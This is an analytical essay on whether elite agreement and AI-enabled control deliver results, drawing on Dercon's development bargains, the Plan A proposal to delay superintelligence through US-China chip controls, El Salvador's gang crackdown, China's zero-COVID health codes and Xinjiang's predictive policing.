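Foreign aid seemed to achieve a lot in Bangladesh and Ghana and very little in Nigeria. In *Political Gambles on Development*, the economist Stefan Dercon (2022) attributes the difference to what each country's elite wanted. He uses "elite" to mean the people with power and influence, such as politicians, senior officials, business leaders and sometimes generals. They usually have an unwritten deal about who controls the state and who profits from it. Dercon calls the deal a development bargain if it includes a real commitment to growth.

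Such a bargain is a gamble because growth creates newly rich people who may push the old elite aside. In Harvard Growth Lab's *#DevTalks* (2022), Dercon illustrates this with Nigeria, where oil brings in about $500 a year for each of 200 million people. That is $100 billion a year, or $1 million each if 100,000 insiders share it. An insider who receives that much has little reason to risk it on economic reform.

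The Blavatnik School of Government, where Dercon teaches, quotes him as saying that development takes off "only when a poor country's elites back it", but he does not think their agreement is enough. The deal must also keep the peace, the state must attempt only what it can do, and the elite must be willing to learn from its mistakes. China's government could direct much of the economy because it inherited two thousand years of centralized bureaucracy. Bangladesh's government was weaker, and did well by leaving much of the work to clothing manufacturers and charities.

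The theory is hard to test because nobody can observe an elite's commitment to growth directly. People may infer that commitment from the growth it is supposed to explain. Dercon admits that he cannot run an experiment on a country's politics.

### Whether greater intelligence would produce agreement

Some people who expect very powerful AI think it will make agreement much easier. On LessWrong, an online forum about AI and rationality, one participant argued that people can solve most coordination problems by being smarter, so today's institutional difficulties will mostly stop mattering within decades. Another worried that this could become an excuse for a small group to take over the world. The first replied that smarter people could cooperate honestly and do less harm than earlier generations did in solving such problems.

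The most detailed plan for elite coordination over AI is *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, which the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It proposes delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The group thinks superintelligence would otherwise arrive around 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, calls a deal between the United States and China the plan's "linchpin". The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones through sales records and electricity use. They would then move the chips to data centres that inspectors from both countries could audit. The planners estimate that these steps would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a government would need more than a decade to build a decisively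 dangerous AI with the other 1.5%.

The two countries would let AI improve until the mid-2030s, pause when it was about as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use it to work on safety. Around 2040 they would give trustworthy AI final control of things like nuclear missiles, while human leaders went on making everyday policy. Plan A calls for AI that would refuse to help a leader attempt a coup, unlike the robot soldiers Davidson and colleagues feared, which would obey one man.

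Plan A assumes that the American government makes only good choices, while other countries follow their own interests. It therefore shows what an agreement might achieve, not that leaders will reach one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who supports the plan, says it isn't likely to happen. Zvi (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, replies "Not with that attitude" to the objections that America would never agree and that China would never agree. He adds that anyone who believes these objections should look for an alternative. That is a fair challenge to the critics, but it doesn't make either government more likely to sign.

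A simple bargaining model shows where intelligence would help. Suppose two countries are racing for a prize worth 100, and the race has a probability r of ending in disaster for both. Country A thinks it would otherwise win with probability a, and country B thinks it would win with probability b. Each will accept a deal only if its share is at least what it expects from racing, so a deal that avoids the disaster can satisfy both only if

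(1 − r)(a + b) ≤ 1.

If A puts its chances of winning at 80%, B puts its own at 40%, and both put the risk of disaster at 10%, they demand 72% and 36% of what is at stake. These demands add up to 108%, so no deal is possible. If they come to believe that the risk is 20%, they demand 64% and 32%, and a deal is possible. With better forecasts, they could also see that their chances of winning can't add up to 120%. Greater intelligence would therefore solve the part of the problem that comes from mistaken beliefs.

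The United States and China would still have to agree on who gets what. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that Plan A attracts China by offering access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least likely to make. Those concessions also change who would win if the deal collapsed. Inspections can reveal cheating, but each government still has to prefer the deal to the race every year until 2040.

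### How Bukele united the government

El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, did not need a deal with his rivals, because his party, Nuevas Ideas, won a large majority in the Legislative Assembly in 2021, two years after he took office. On its first day, 1 May 2021, the new Assembly dismissed the attorney general and all five judges of the constitutional chamber of the Supreme Court. It later forced many older judges to retire. The new constitutional judges ruled that Bukele could run for a second consecutive term, which the constitution had been understood to forbid, and in 2024 he won it with about 85% of the vote.

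Gangs killed more than 80 people during one weekend in March 2022. On 27 March the Assembly approved a state of exception, an emergency regime meant to last 30 days, and it has renewed the regime every month since. According to Diario Digital Cronio's *Asamblea extiende el régimen de excepción en El Salvador* (2026), the 57th extension passed by 57 votes to 1 on 24 November 2026. The regime suspends the right to a legal defence, the usual 72-hour limit on detention without a court hearing, and the privacy of letters and telecommunications.

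The police and army made over 52,000 arrests in the first six months, according to the National Law Review. In December 2022, about 10,000 police and soldiers surrounded Soyapango, a city of nearly 300,000 people, and searched it for gang members. *Crime Impacts of El Salvador's Crackdown Policy* (Santos, Silverio-Murillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prison population grew by 150% within a year. The government built a prison with room for 40,000 to help hold the new prisoners. By November 2026 it had detained 93,694 people, according to Infobae's *El Salvador prorrogó el régimen de excepción ante alertas por reclutamiento* (2026).

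*Bukele Government Dismantled Gang Presence in El Salvador*, by Martínez, Martínez and Lemus, describes visits to 14 communities that gangs had ruled for years. Ten months into the crackdown, the gangs' territorial control, extortion income and internal organization had all broken down. The three journalists work for El Faro, a news outlet that has published damaging investigations of Bukele, so they had no obvious reason to flatter him.

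### How much of the fall in murders came from the crackdown

The official murder rate had been falling for years before the mass arrests:

| Year | Murders per 100,000 people |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 106 |
| 2016 | 84 |
| 2017 | 83 |
| 2018 | 53 |
| 2019 | 38 |
| 2020 | 21 |
| 2021 | 18 |
| 2022 | about 8 |
| 2023 | 2.4 |
| 2024 | 1.9 |
| 2025 | 1.3 |
| 2026 (reported in July) | 0.9 |

The rates up to 2021, rounded to whole numbers, come from *El Salvador Achieves Record Low Homicides* (2025), published by the pro-government site El Salvador in English. The latest rate comes from the same site's *El Salvador Records Lowest Homicide Rate in Its Modern History* (2026). The Tico Times' *El Salvador Logs Lowest Murder Rate in 30 Years Amid Gang Crackdown* (2024) gives 495 murders for 2022 and 154 for 2023. The 2024 rate comes from ABC News' *El Salvador closes 2024 with a record low number of homicides*.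 The 2025 rate, which represents 82 murders, comes from The Tico Times' *El Salvador Reports Record Low Homicide Rate Due To Gang Crackdown* (2026).

About 84% of the fall in the homicide rate since 2015 came before the state of exception. Inter-American Dialogue's *El Salvador* (2025) notes that the rate had already halved by 2018, under the previous president. Bukele's supporters can reply that the rate fell proportionally faster afterward, by a factor of twenty in the five years after 2021, compared with a factor of six in the previous six years.

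From 2015 to 2021 the murder rate fell by an average of about 26% a year. If that trend had continued, the rate would have reached 5.6 in 2025, or about 350 murders instead of the official 82. If the rate had stayed at its 2021 level, there would have been about 1,140. The crackdown may therefore have prevented between 270 and 1,060 murders in 2025, if the official count is right and one of these assumptions is close to the truth.

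The earlier decline in murders might not have continued, because the gangs may have been able to reverse it. El Faro's investigations, summarized in ABC Color's *Régimen de excepción en El Salvador cumple 4 años de vigencia* (2026), found that Bukele's government had a secret pact with the gangs, and that the pact's collapse led to a weekend of killings in March 2022. Gangs killed about as many people that weekend as were murdered in all of 2025. If El Faro is right, the murder rate in 2020 and 2021 was low partly because of a concession that gang leaders could withdraw.

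El Salvador had tried a gang truce in 2012. El Salvador Now's *Did El Salvador’s Gang Truce Lead to More Violence?* (2025) describes one study that concluded the truce saved some 5,500 lives and others that found much less benefit. The truce broke down, and the country's murder rate peaked in 2015. Mass imprisonment has lasted longer than the truce did, and it has removed the people who could break a new truce.

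Critics also dispute how the government counts murders. The official figures leave out suspects whom police or soldiers kill in clashes, and many of the bodies found in hidden graves. But the undercounting would have to be very large to explain the whole decline. If officials had missed two murders for every one they counted in 2025, the rate would still have been 3.9 per 100,000 people, less than a quarter of the 2021 rate.

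### Who paid for it

Most of the prisoners have not had a trial. La Nación's *El Salvador mantiene sin juicio al 90% de detenidos* reports about 10,500 convictions and 244 acquittals by October 2026, with almost 90% of the detainees still waiting for a verdict. Bukele has acknowledged releasing about 8,000 people, whom his officials describe as a "margin of error".

The human rights group Socorro Jurídico estimates that a third of the detainees, about 31,000 people, are innocent. The group has an interest in finding abuses, and the government in denying them, but the estimate isn't implausible. By common estimates, the gangs had 60,000 to 70,000 members before the crackdown. Even if the police caught every one of them, at least 23,000 detainees were not members. Some of these non-members helped the gangs willingly, and others helped because the gangs would have killed them if they refused.

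In this comparison, an innocent detainee is a false positive. The 8,000 people released amount to about 27 per 100,000 residents per year of the crackdown. Socorro Jurídico's estimate works out to about 105 per 100,000 per year, almost exactly the murder rate in 2015. Prison is usually better than death, and the gangs also raped, extorted and drove people from their homes. But a young man in a poor neighbourhood now faces a considerable risk from the police in place of a high risk from the gangs.

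Hundreds of people have also died in custody. Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026) gives Socorro Jurídico's count as 592 by November 2026, and says 94% of the dead did not fit the profile of a gang member. The group had counted 504 by March, so about 11 prisoners are still dying each month. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; El Salvador* (2026) found that nobody appeared to have been held accountable for the deaths it covered. Adding an average year's deaths in custody to the 82 murders in 2025 would raise the rate from 1.3 to about 3.3 per 100,000 people.

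Safety has also improved unevenly. Zulver and Ruelle, in *El Salvador's crackdown on gang violence has failed to make life safer*, report that women still face serious violence. Bishop, Boerman and Montgomery found that the gains varied across the country, and saw little reason to expect them to last. So far they have been wrong about the murder rate, but nobody knows what will happen if the government releases tens of thousands of prisoners.

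Despite all this, about 85% of Salvadorans support the state of exception, according to ABC Color. Some may be afraid to tell a pollster otherwise, but fear can hardly explain most of the support, because daily life has improved so much. A government can also do terrible things and remain very popular if the harm is concentrated on a small share of the people. If 31,000 innocent prisoners each have five close relatives, about 3% of the population has been directly affected.

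This popularity limits what we can learn from El Salvador about control by decree. Bukele imposed order on gang members and on people the police mistook for them, but most Salvadorans wanted him to do it. His soldiers were not firing on crowds of their neighbours, and they had little reason to expect that a new government would soon put them on trial.

### Honduras and Ecuador

Crackdowns like Bukele's usually fail. American Affairs observes that military campaigns against crime in Latin America since the Cold War have almost always led to more violence, except in some conflicts with guerrillas. El Salvador imprisoned large numbers of gang members in the early 2000s, and the gangs used the prisons to organize. The governments behind these failed crackdowns also wanted fewer murders, so disagreement about the goal doesn't explain why they failed.

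Honduras has the same two main gangs as El Salvador, MS-13 and Barrio 18. Its president, Xiomara Castro, declared a state of emergency in November 2022, at first only in certain neighbourhoods of the two largest cities. RANE's *The Appeal and Perils of Crime Crackdowns in Latin America, Part 1* (2023) describes it as similar to El Salvador's but "significantly less extensive". The murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 in 2022 to about 26 in 2024, continuing a decline that had begun a decade earlier. Extortion remained common. The gangs also kept much of their power in prison, and in June 2023 an attack by gang members killed 46 inmates at a women's prison near the capital.

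Ecuador's crackdown began in January 2024, after a gang leader disappeared from prison and gunmen took over a television studio during a live broadcast. President Daniel Noboa declared an "internal armed conflict", named 22 gangs as terrorist groups and sent soldiers into the streets and prisons. Murders fell by more than a tenth that year, but in 2025 they rose to the highest level on record.

Castro's party had no majority in Congress, and Ecuador's Constitutional Court struck down several of Noboa's emergency decrees, so someone who believes in elite coordination could say that neither president controlled the state. But the countries also differed in ways unrelated to unity. Ecuador's gangs help export cocaine, which gives them money, weapons and foreign partners. When soldiers arrest a leader, others fight over his share of the trade. El Salvador's gangs were poorer and lived mainly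 by extorting their neighbours, who knew who they were. Many members had gang tattoos on their faces.

El Salvador also detained a far larger share of its population than Ecuador or Honduras. To match it, Ecuador would have to hold about 265,000 extra prisoners, and its prisons now hold a little over 30,000 people. Honduras would have to find room for about 150,000. Even with unanimous support in parliament, either country would still have needed to build the prisons and hire the guards. With only three countries and so many differences between them, we can't tell how much Bukele's control of the courts and the Assembly contributed, but he could hardly have held so many people without trial if independent judges had been able to release them.

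### Agreement, capacity and knowledge

El Salvador had the capacity to carry out its order because it is small, its gangs were easy to find, and it could build prisons quickly. Given that capacity, agreement at the top made a great difference, because nobody in the government could stop the arrests. Dercon advises states not to attempt more than they can handle, and limited capacity explains the results in Ecuador and Honduras at least as well as disagreement among their elites does.

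A united government can still choose a policy that doesn't work. In 2021, the same government made the cryptocurrency Bitcoin legal tender, and Economics Observatory's *The development challenge in El Salvador* concludes that this brought no material gains. Bukele had the same legislature and loyal officials for both policies. Salvadorans who thought Bitcoin was a bad idea mostly ignored it, so the mistake did them little harm, but people can't ignore a policy that puts them in prison.

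The crackdown has not yet produced a development bargain either. Economists had long thought that crime was holding back El Salvador's economy. The Economics Observatory notes that murder and street robbery have collapsed and fewer people are emigrating, yet there is no clear sign of the expected boom. Dercon's standard for success is growth of at least 3% per person a year over long periods, with progress in health and education. It may be too early to judge El Salvador by that standard.

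United elites can also agree on a mistake, as China's leaders did when they kept collecting grain during the famine. People who disagree with a policy are often the ones who would notice it failing. In 2025 Salvadoran police arrested Ruth López, a lawyer who investigated corruption for the human rights group Cristosal, and the group then moved its staff out of the country. Bukele has said he may release about 5,000 people who collaborated with the gangs only occasionally, which suggests he can correct some errors. But a government commission would choose them, and an innocent prisoner it overlooked would have no independent court to turn to.

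This is a weakness in the argument that smarter people would coordinate better. Greater intelligence might help leaders find out what works, but it wouldn't make them care about the people harmed. Bukele presumably knows that thousands of innocent people have been in his prisons, since he has released some of them. Most voters seem to consider that an acceptable tradeoff, and being better informed may not change their minds.

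### What AI did and could have done

Bukele's method needed soldiers, police and prisons. The police made their first 52,000 arrests before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so chatbots like today's cannot have guided those arrests. It's less clear how much the police used other software, such as facial recognition or programs for searching intercepted messages. The state of exception gives them wide legal freedom to use such software, and the government says the remaining gang members communicate through encrypted services and social media.

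AI could have improved detection. For example, it might have found from phone records that a man the police arrested for his tattoos had not spoken to a gang member in ten years. It would have helped less in deciding whether a shopkeeper who paid a gang was its accomplice or its victim, because the payments would look the same. AI could also have sorted through the evidence against 93,000 people much faster than prosecutors have. But faster sorting would not free anyone unless judges were willing to acquit, and the Assembly had replaced many of the judges.

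Better detection might therefore have meant fewer innocent prisoners, if the government had wanted that. AI enforcement would have added less because the soldiers were willing to follow Bukele's orders, though they have not yet faced one that most of the country opposed.

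## China's zero-COVID controls, 2020 to 2022

El Salvador's soldiers filled its prisons with little help from software, but in China during the COVID-19 pandemic, a phone app determined whether hundreds of millions of people could board a train or enter a supermarket. The app was part of the zero-COVID policy, under which the government tried to end every outbreak rather than just slow the virus down. Deaths stayed very low for two years, but in 2022 the policy failed to contain a new variant, and the government abandoned it that December.

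### How the system worked

On 23 January 2020 the government sealed off Wuhan, the city where the pandemic began. From then on, officials responded to outbreaks by locking down the surrounding area, which could range from a few buildings to a whole city. They tested the residents, isolated anyone infected and quarantined their contacts.

*Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (Liu, 2021) describes how the health code controlled people's movement. Users registered with their names and identity numbers and answered questions about their symptoms, travel and contacts. The software combined their answers with their location history and any test results, and gave each user a colour. Green meant they could move freely. In 2020 yellow usually meant seven days of quarantine at home, and red meant fourteen. At the entrance to a shop or housing compound, users scanned a printed code, which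 recorded the visit and brought up their current colour, and an inspector let them in or turned them away.

Most cities ran their own versions of the health code, and travellers often had to register again in each one. *COVID-19 and Health Code* reports that the codes covered over 300 cities and had at least 900 million users. The Irish Times' *Coronavirus* describes an analysis that found the software appeared to share information with the police.

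### The people behind the app

Software assigned the health code colours and kept the records, but people did almost everything else. Liu and two assistants interviewed 38 users in the spring of 2020, including a community official whose supervisor sent her to check codes on an old housing estate with no walls. She had to block the gaps with iron fences, which residents kept breaking or jumping over. Police officers came along too, and she said their uniforms helped, although they never really arrested anyone.

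*Nearly 4 million community workers fighting on front line of epidemic control* (China's National Health Commission, 2020) reports about one neighbourhood worker for every 350 residents. *Topologies of power in China's grid-style social management during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Habich-Sobiegalla and Plümmer, 2022) gives a similar number of "grid managers", who patrol small sections of a neighbourhood. These workers guarded gates, took temperatures, telephoned people in quarantine and saw to their daily needs.

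China's neighbourhood workforce was about half as dense as the Stasi, which had one full-time employee for every 180 East Germans. But many volunteers, private guards, police officers and medical staff also worked on the controls. Technology saved some labour. In Changzhou, for example, gates with facial recognition let residents in and took their temperatures.

Compliance was far from perfect. Some of Liu's interviewees showed inspectors an old screenshot of a green code, or lied about a sore throat to avoid quarantine. Inspectors let their neighbours through without checking them, and one man who had visited more than ten cities said the code was useless in 95% of the places he went. These gaps did little harm in 2020 because hardly anyone outside the outbreak areas had the virus.

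### Two years of low deaths

By the end of 2021, mainland China had reported about 102,000 infections and 4,636 deaths, or 3.3 deaths per million people. The United States had reported over 800,000 deaths, or about 2,400 per million. China's figures for Wuhan are probably too low, but even if the true national toll was twenty times the official one, China's death rate would still have been less than 3% of America's.

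Contact tracing seems to have been very thorough. *Development and utility of a close contact information management system*, a report by the system's own developers, covers 55,888 close contacts in Guangzhou up to October 2021, of whom staff reached all but seven.

Web searches also provide some evidence that doesn't depend on official death counts. *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* uses the number of searches for terms related to mourning and funerals to estimate that about 1.48 million fewer people died between January 2020 and November 2022 than would have died in normal times. Search data are a rough guide to deaths, but the estimate fits with China having little COVID-19 in that period, when masks and distancing may have reduced other infections too.

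### Omicron and the Shanghai lockdown

The Omicron variant, which spread around the world from late 2021, was much more contagious than the original virus. Suppose that an infected person would infect R others without any controls, and that controls prevent a share c of these infections. An outbreak shrinks only if

R(1 − c) < 1, or c > 1 − 1/R.

If each case would infect three other people without controls, roughly the value for the original virus, controls have to prevent more than 67% of infections for an outbreak to shrink. If each case would infect ten, which is within the range of estimates for Omicron, they have to prevent more than 90%. Over two rounds of infection, controls that prevent 80% would reduce 100 cases of the original virus to 60 and then 36, but 100 cases of Omicron would grow to 200 and then 400.

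Shanghai, a city of 25 million people, tried to control Omicron by closing only the affected areas. When this failed, the city locked down for about two months from late March 2022. Many residents ran short of food, and officials sent infected people to crowded quarantine centres. The city's economic output in the second quarter was 13.7% lower than a year earlier. The lockdown eventually suppressed the outbreak, which killed 588 people according to official figures.

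Routine mass testing was meant to catch outbreaks before they required another lockdown like Shanghai's. Caixin Global's *As Mass Covid Testing Becomes China's New Normal* (2022) reports that cities with outbreaks usually tested all residents every 48 hours, and that regular testing across the country could cost about 1.8% of GDP. Analysts quoted in The China Project's *No more easy money from mass testing despite COVID zero* estimated that China carried out 10.8 billion tests between April and June 2022, or nearly 120 million a day, and that these cost $24.3 billion. According to Jiemian's *PCR tests for all in Shanghai, just 15 minutes away*, the big cities alone would need 200,000 testing sites with at least three workers each. That is at least 600,000 workers, more than six times the full-time staff of the Stasi.

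Meanwhile the government did little to prepare for the end of the policy. *The Sudden End of Zero-Covid* (Pei 2023) explains that Xi Jinping, China's leader, threatened in March to punish officials who lost control of outbreaks, and in May told the party to fight anyone who questioned the policy. An official who stocked up on fever medicine or pushed harder to vaccinate the elderly might have seemed to doubt that zero-COVID would last. As in the Great Leap Forward, fear kept officials from making preparations they could see were needed.

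### The Henan bank depositors

In April 2022 several rural banks in Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their money. Depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest, and found that their health codes had turned red. Shanghai Daily's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* identifies the two people responsible as Feng Xianbin, an official on the city party committee that oversees the police and courts, and Zhang Linlin, the head of the city's Communist Youth League. Both held senior positions in Zhengzhou's pandemic command, and they had three other officials turn the codes red.

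They turned 1,317 depositors' codes red, although only 446 of them were in Zhengzhou. In June, the city's anti-corruption authority removed Feng from his posts, demoted Zhang and gave the other three lighter penalties. Sixth Tone reported the following month that depositors' codes were still turning red. Depositors nevertheless held a large protest in Zhengzhou on 10 July, which ended in violence.

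The Henan case is a small example of how software can reduce a ruler's dependence on enforcers. In Zhengzhou, five people could restrict the movements of over a thousand without sending an officer to anyone's door. But inspectors still had to enforce the red codes at each entrance, and most of them presumably believed the people they were turning away might be infectious.

### The end of zero-COVID

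In October 2022 a Communist Party congress gave Xi a third term. On 10 November the party's top leaders approved 20 measures that relaxed the controls slightly. Hong Kong Free Press' *Cities across China cancel mass Covid-19 testing after some virus measures eased* (2022) reports that several cities dropped routine testing the following week, even though China was recording over 20,000 new infections a day.

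On 24 November a fire in a block of flats in Ürümqi, the capital of the Xinjiang region, killed ten people, according to the local authorities. Much of the city had been under lockdown for more than three months. Many people believed that the restrictions had trapped residents or delayed the fire engines, but the authorities denied this.

Protests spread to many cities over the next few days. They became known as the White Paper protests because demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which carried no slogan the police could object to. The political scientist Patricia Thornton writes that the protests united urban workers who had lost income with students and middle-class residents who were tired of lockdowns, while Chinese students abroad supported them online.

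Pei infers from party documents that Xi decided at an unannounced emergency meeting on 27 November to end zero-COVID. That morning the party's main newspaper had promised to maintain the policy "unswervingly". The next day, a commentary under the same pen name didn't mention it. On 7 December the government ended most of the restrictions, including routine mass testing and most health code checks.

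The police were already tracking down protesters. Some told journalists that officers had called them or come to their homes within days of the demonstrations, apparently after tracing phones that had been nearby. Police detained some protesters, and censors removed videos of the protests.

The virus then infected perhaps 90% of the population within weeks. China reported about 81,000 deaths in hospital by 30 January 2023. *Excess mortality in Mainland China* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of how many more people died than would normally be expected. Four national estimates ranged from 0.71 million to 1.87 million extra deaths. All four relied on indirect evidence such as web searches, obituaries or a household survey, and the review rated them at high risk of bias. *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2023) modelled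 the spread of the virus and estimated 1.41 million deaths.

Local death registers are more reliable. In one Shanghai town of 66,703 people, officials registered 317 deaths in December and January, when about 125 would have been normal. At the rate implied by the official national count, the town would have had about four extra deaths instead of 192. The official count left out deaths at home, and Shanghai's population is older than average, but these differences alone seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

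Even 1.87 million deaths would be about 1,300 per million people, compared with roughly 3,300 per million reported in the United States by early 2023. Zero-COVID therefore probably saved many lives, partly by delaying most infections until after vaccines were available. A planned exit could have saved more. Fung and colleagues describe a model from May 2022 that projected 1.55 million deaths if the virus spread freely and came with recommendations for reopening safely. The leadership had seven months to act on that forecast, so a more accurate one from an AI adviser might not have made much difference.

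### Why the government gave up

Pei thinks the cost of zero-COVID and its failure to contain Omicron were the main reasons the government abandoned it. By the time the policy ended, manufacturing had been shrinking for four months. Local governments had to pay for most of the controls while their income from land sales was falling. China Economic Review's *COVID curbs cost Chinese provinces over $50 billion* reports that the about 20 provinces that disclosed their spending spent at least $51.6 billion on containment in 2022. Pei thinks the protests were too small to threaten the party but turned a gradual exit into a sudden one.

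Deng Yuwen, a former deputy editor of a party newspaper, gives the protesters more credit. In the South China Morning Post's *How political and economic pressure led to Beijing’s abrupt U-turn on zero-Covid*, he calls the protests a major factor in speeding up the decision. Pei also believes that protest affected the timing. The government had begun to relax the controls two weeks before the fire, so protest can't be the whole explanation. But on 22 November its pandemic task force was still promising that zero-COVID would continue. Without the protests, there might have been another winter of lockdowns.

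Cost and Omicron are largely the same explanation for the end of zero-COVID. A long enough lockdown could still suppress the virus, as it had in Shanghai. But by November 2022 Omicron was spreading in many cities at once, and China could not afford to lock them all down for that long.

Local officials may also have ended the policy faster than Xi intended. ChinaSource's *The Collapse of Zero-COVID* quotes the writer Zhuoran Li, who argues that local officials took vague instructions from Beijing as permission to reopen and rushed ahead for fear of being left behind. If so, millions of people stopped enforcing the policy because they thought Xi wanted them to.

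### Was it "threshold whiplash"?

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, see the reversal as an example of a wider problem with predictive software. A government has to choose how suspicious someone must look before it acts, and any threshold will either catch too many innocent people or miss too many real threats. They argue that this leads to "threshold whiplash", in which officials tighten controls until there is a backlash, and the leadership then abruptly loosens them and tries to repair its image.

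Local officials had good reason to be too strict, because an outbreak could end their careers while an unnecessary quarantine usually brought no penalty. One student in Liu's study had his health code turn red for no apparent reason. He waited anxiously at home until it turned green again at two in the morning, and nobody ever explained why. Officials also kept people from Hubei, the province around Wuhan, in quarantine after their codes had turned green.

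The protests were mainly a response to lockdowns, not to mistakes by the app. By November 2022 officials were confining whole buildings and districts, and a perfectly accurate health code would not have prevented this, because Omicron was spreading there. In December the government largely stopped using the system, rather than choosing a more lenient threshold, and let nearly everyone catch the virus.

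"Cycles" is also a strong word for one national reversal. Some cities loosened their controls in November and then tightened them again, but they were responding to rising infections, not to a backlash. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that the government suppressed dissent while it relaxed the health rules, so only one of its two kinds of control loosened. Threshold whiplash describes how suddenly zero-COVID ended better than it explains why the policy ended.

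More capable AI could have replaced many inspectors with automatic gates and made most of the phone calls to people in quarantine. Workers would still have had to take most swabs, deliver food and move people to quarantine centres. China's leaders evidently still value those workers. According to the South China Morning Post's *It helped China enforce zero-Covid*, they later ordered officials to build a system of professional community workers within five years, with secure pay and greater "political awareness".

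## Xinjiang: predictive policing of a minority

Years before the health codes, police in Xinjiang, a region in China's far northwest, were using software to help decide whom to lock up. Their main targets were the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people of about 11 million. By common estimates, officials interned around a million Uyghurs and members of smaller Muslim groups.

In 2009 Uyghur rioters in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese. From 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. The government began its "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism" in 2014. It greatly expanded the campaign after Chen Quanguo became the region's party secretary in 2016 and demanded surveillance with no blind spots.

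### What the software looked for

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the system at the centre of the campaign, gathers data about everyone in Xinjiang and sends police officers and officials the names of people to investigate. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officers' phone app in early 2018 and had a Berlin security company reverse-engineer it. Human Rights Watch published the results in *China's Algorithms of Repression* in 2019.

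Machines collected much of the data. Cameras recognized faces and number plates, "wifi sniffers" recorded the identifying codes of phones and computers, and some checkpoints copied the codes of passing phones without telling their owners. Petrol stations required drivers to swipe their identity cards. The platform also drew on records of electricity use and package deliveries. Officials typed in the rest during home visits, including each person's height, blood type, car colour, religious status and bank account number.

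The app then sent officers on "investigative missions" to check on people who had, for example, used an unusual amount of electricity, left the area where they were registered, stayed abroad "too long" or let their phones go "off-grid". The officer had to question the person, choose an explanation from a menu (for electricity use, the options included renovation and new appliances), and record whether the police should investigate further. The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and treated avoiding the front door as a warning sign.

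Many of these alerts seem to have come from very simple rules. For example, the platform alerted an officer to investigate if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner. Human Rights Watch found the platform less sophisticated than the authorities claimed, though its researchers could examine only the app, not the central computers. Sania and colleagues likewise conclude that the police combined advanced data collection, including cameras with software meant to recognize Uyghur faces, with simple rules for choosing whom to detain. An American intelligence contractor quoted by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) instead described the platform as a "cybernetic brain" that replaced human judgement.

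Some rules required officers to investigate people because a relative had gone missing, moved away or bought a new phone number. Such rules quickly increase the number of suspects. If the software flags one person in 100 for their own behaviour, and also flags ten relatives and contacts of each, up to 11 people in 100 become suspects.

The app also monitored the officers. It logged where they were when they filed a report, scored their performance and let their superiors assign them tasks. This was an attempt to solve the principal-agent problem with software. It had limited success, because the app could record that an officer had visited a house but not whether he had questioned people honestly. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) cites an official who said that he and his colleagues could never have finished all the checks if they had done them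 seriously. When the system lost track of a villager, they would ask him whether he had been working in his fields, wait for a yes and fill in the form.

### From an alert to a camp

Secret Chinese documents that ICIJ published in 2019 as the China Cables show what happened to the people the platform flagged. One bulletin covers about a week in June 2017, when the platform produced 24,412 names in southern Xinjiang. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the fullest breakdown of the results:

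| Outcome | People |
|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" camps | 15,683 |
| Criminally detained | 706 |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 |
| Not yet dealt with | 5,508 |

These figures leave about 400 people unaccounted for. Of the 18,485 people whose cases officials had settled, 89% lost their freedom, so the human check removed few of the people the software had flagged. ICIJ reports that officials could not find some of the others, and that some had died and other people were using their identity cards.

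The camps' operating manual, also among the leaked documents, required staff to double-lock the dormitories and hold detainees for at least a year, although some former detainees say they left sooner. Detainees earned points for "ideological transformation", which affected when they could speak to their families and leave. The police were to keep them in sight for another year after their release. The manual required staff never to allow "abnormal deaths", but former detainees have described torture and deaths from poor conditions.

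Another leaked document, the Aksu List, gives the reasons for individual detentions. It names more than 2,000 people whom officials sent to camps in one part of Xinjiang, about half of them women. Human Rights Watch concluded that the vast majority had done nothing illegal or violent. One woman was detained because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which turned out to be her sister's, and one man because he had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. The list gives "terrorism" or "extremism" as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but contains no allegation that any of these people committed, planned or supported violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of something a relative had done.

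Officials also had targets to meet. The official who described the faked checks said that the early arrests were of people who had spread terrorist videos, given money to a militant group or taken part in riots. Then every area received a quota, and the police began arresting drunkards, street fighters and lazy people and calling them extremists, much as officials during the Great Leap Forward had reported grain that didn't exist to satisfy their superiors. If anyone later trained an AI system on these arrests, it would learn to treat drinking and idleness as signs of religious extremism.

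### How many people, and how many police

Human Rights Watch cites estimates of up to one million people in the camps, out of 13 million Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang. According to ICIJ's *About the China Cables Investigation*, a United Nations human rights committee heard credible reports of the same number. LiCAS.news' *Big data program in China targets Xinjiang's Muslims* estimates that the camps had held up to 1.8 million people since early 2017, including those who had left. So between one in thirteen and one in seven Turkic Muslims may have spent time in a camp. Many then went to prison, and an estimated half a million people were still in prison in September 2022. The UN human rights office said that year that China's actions may amount to crimes against humanity.

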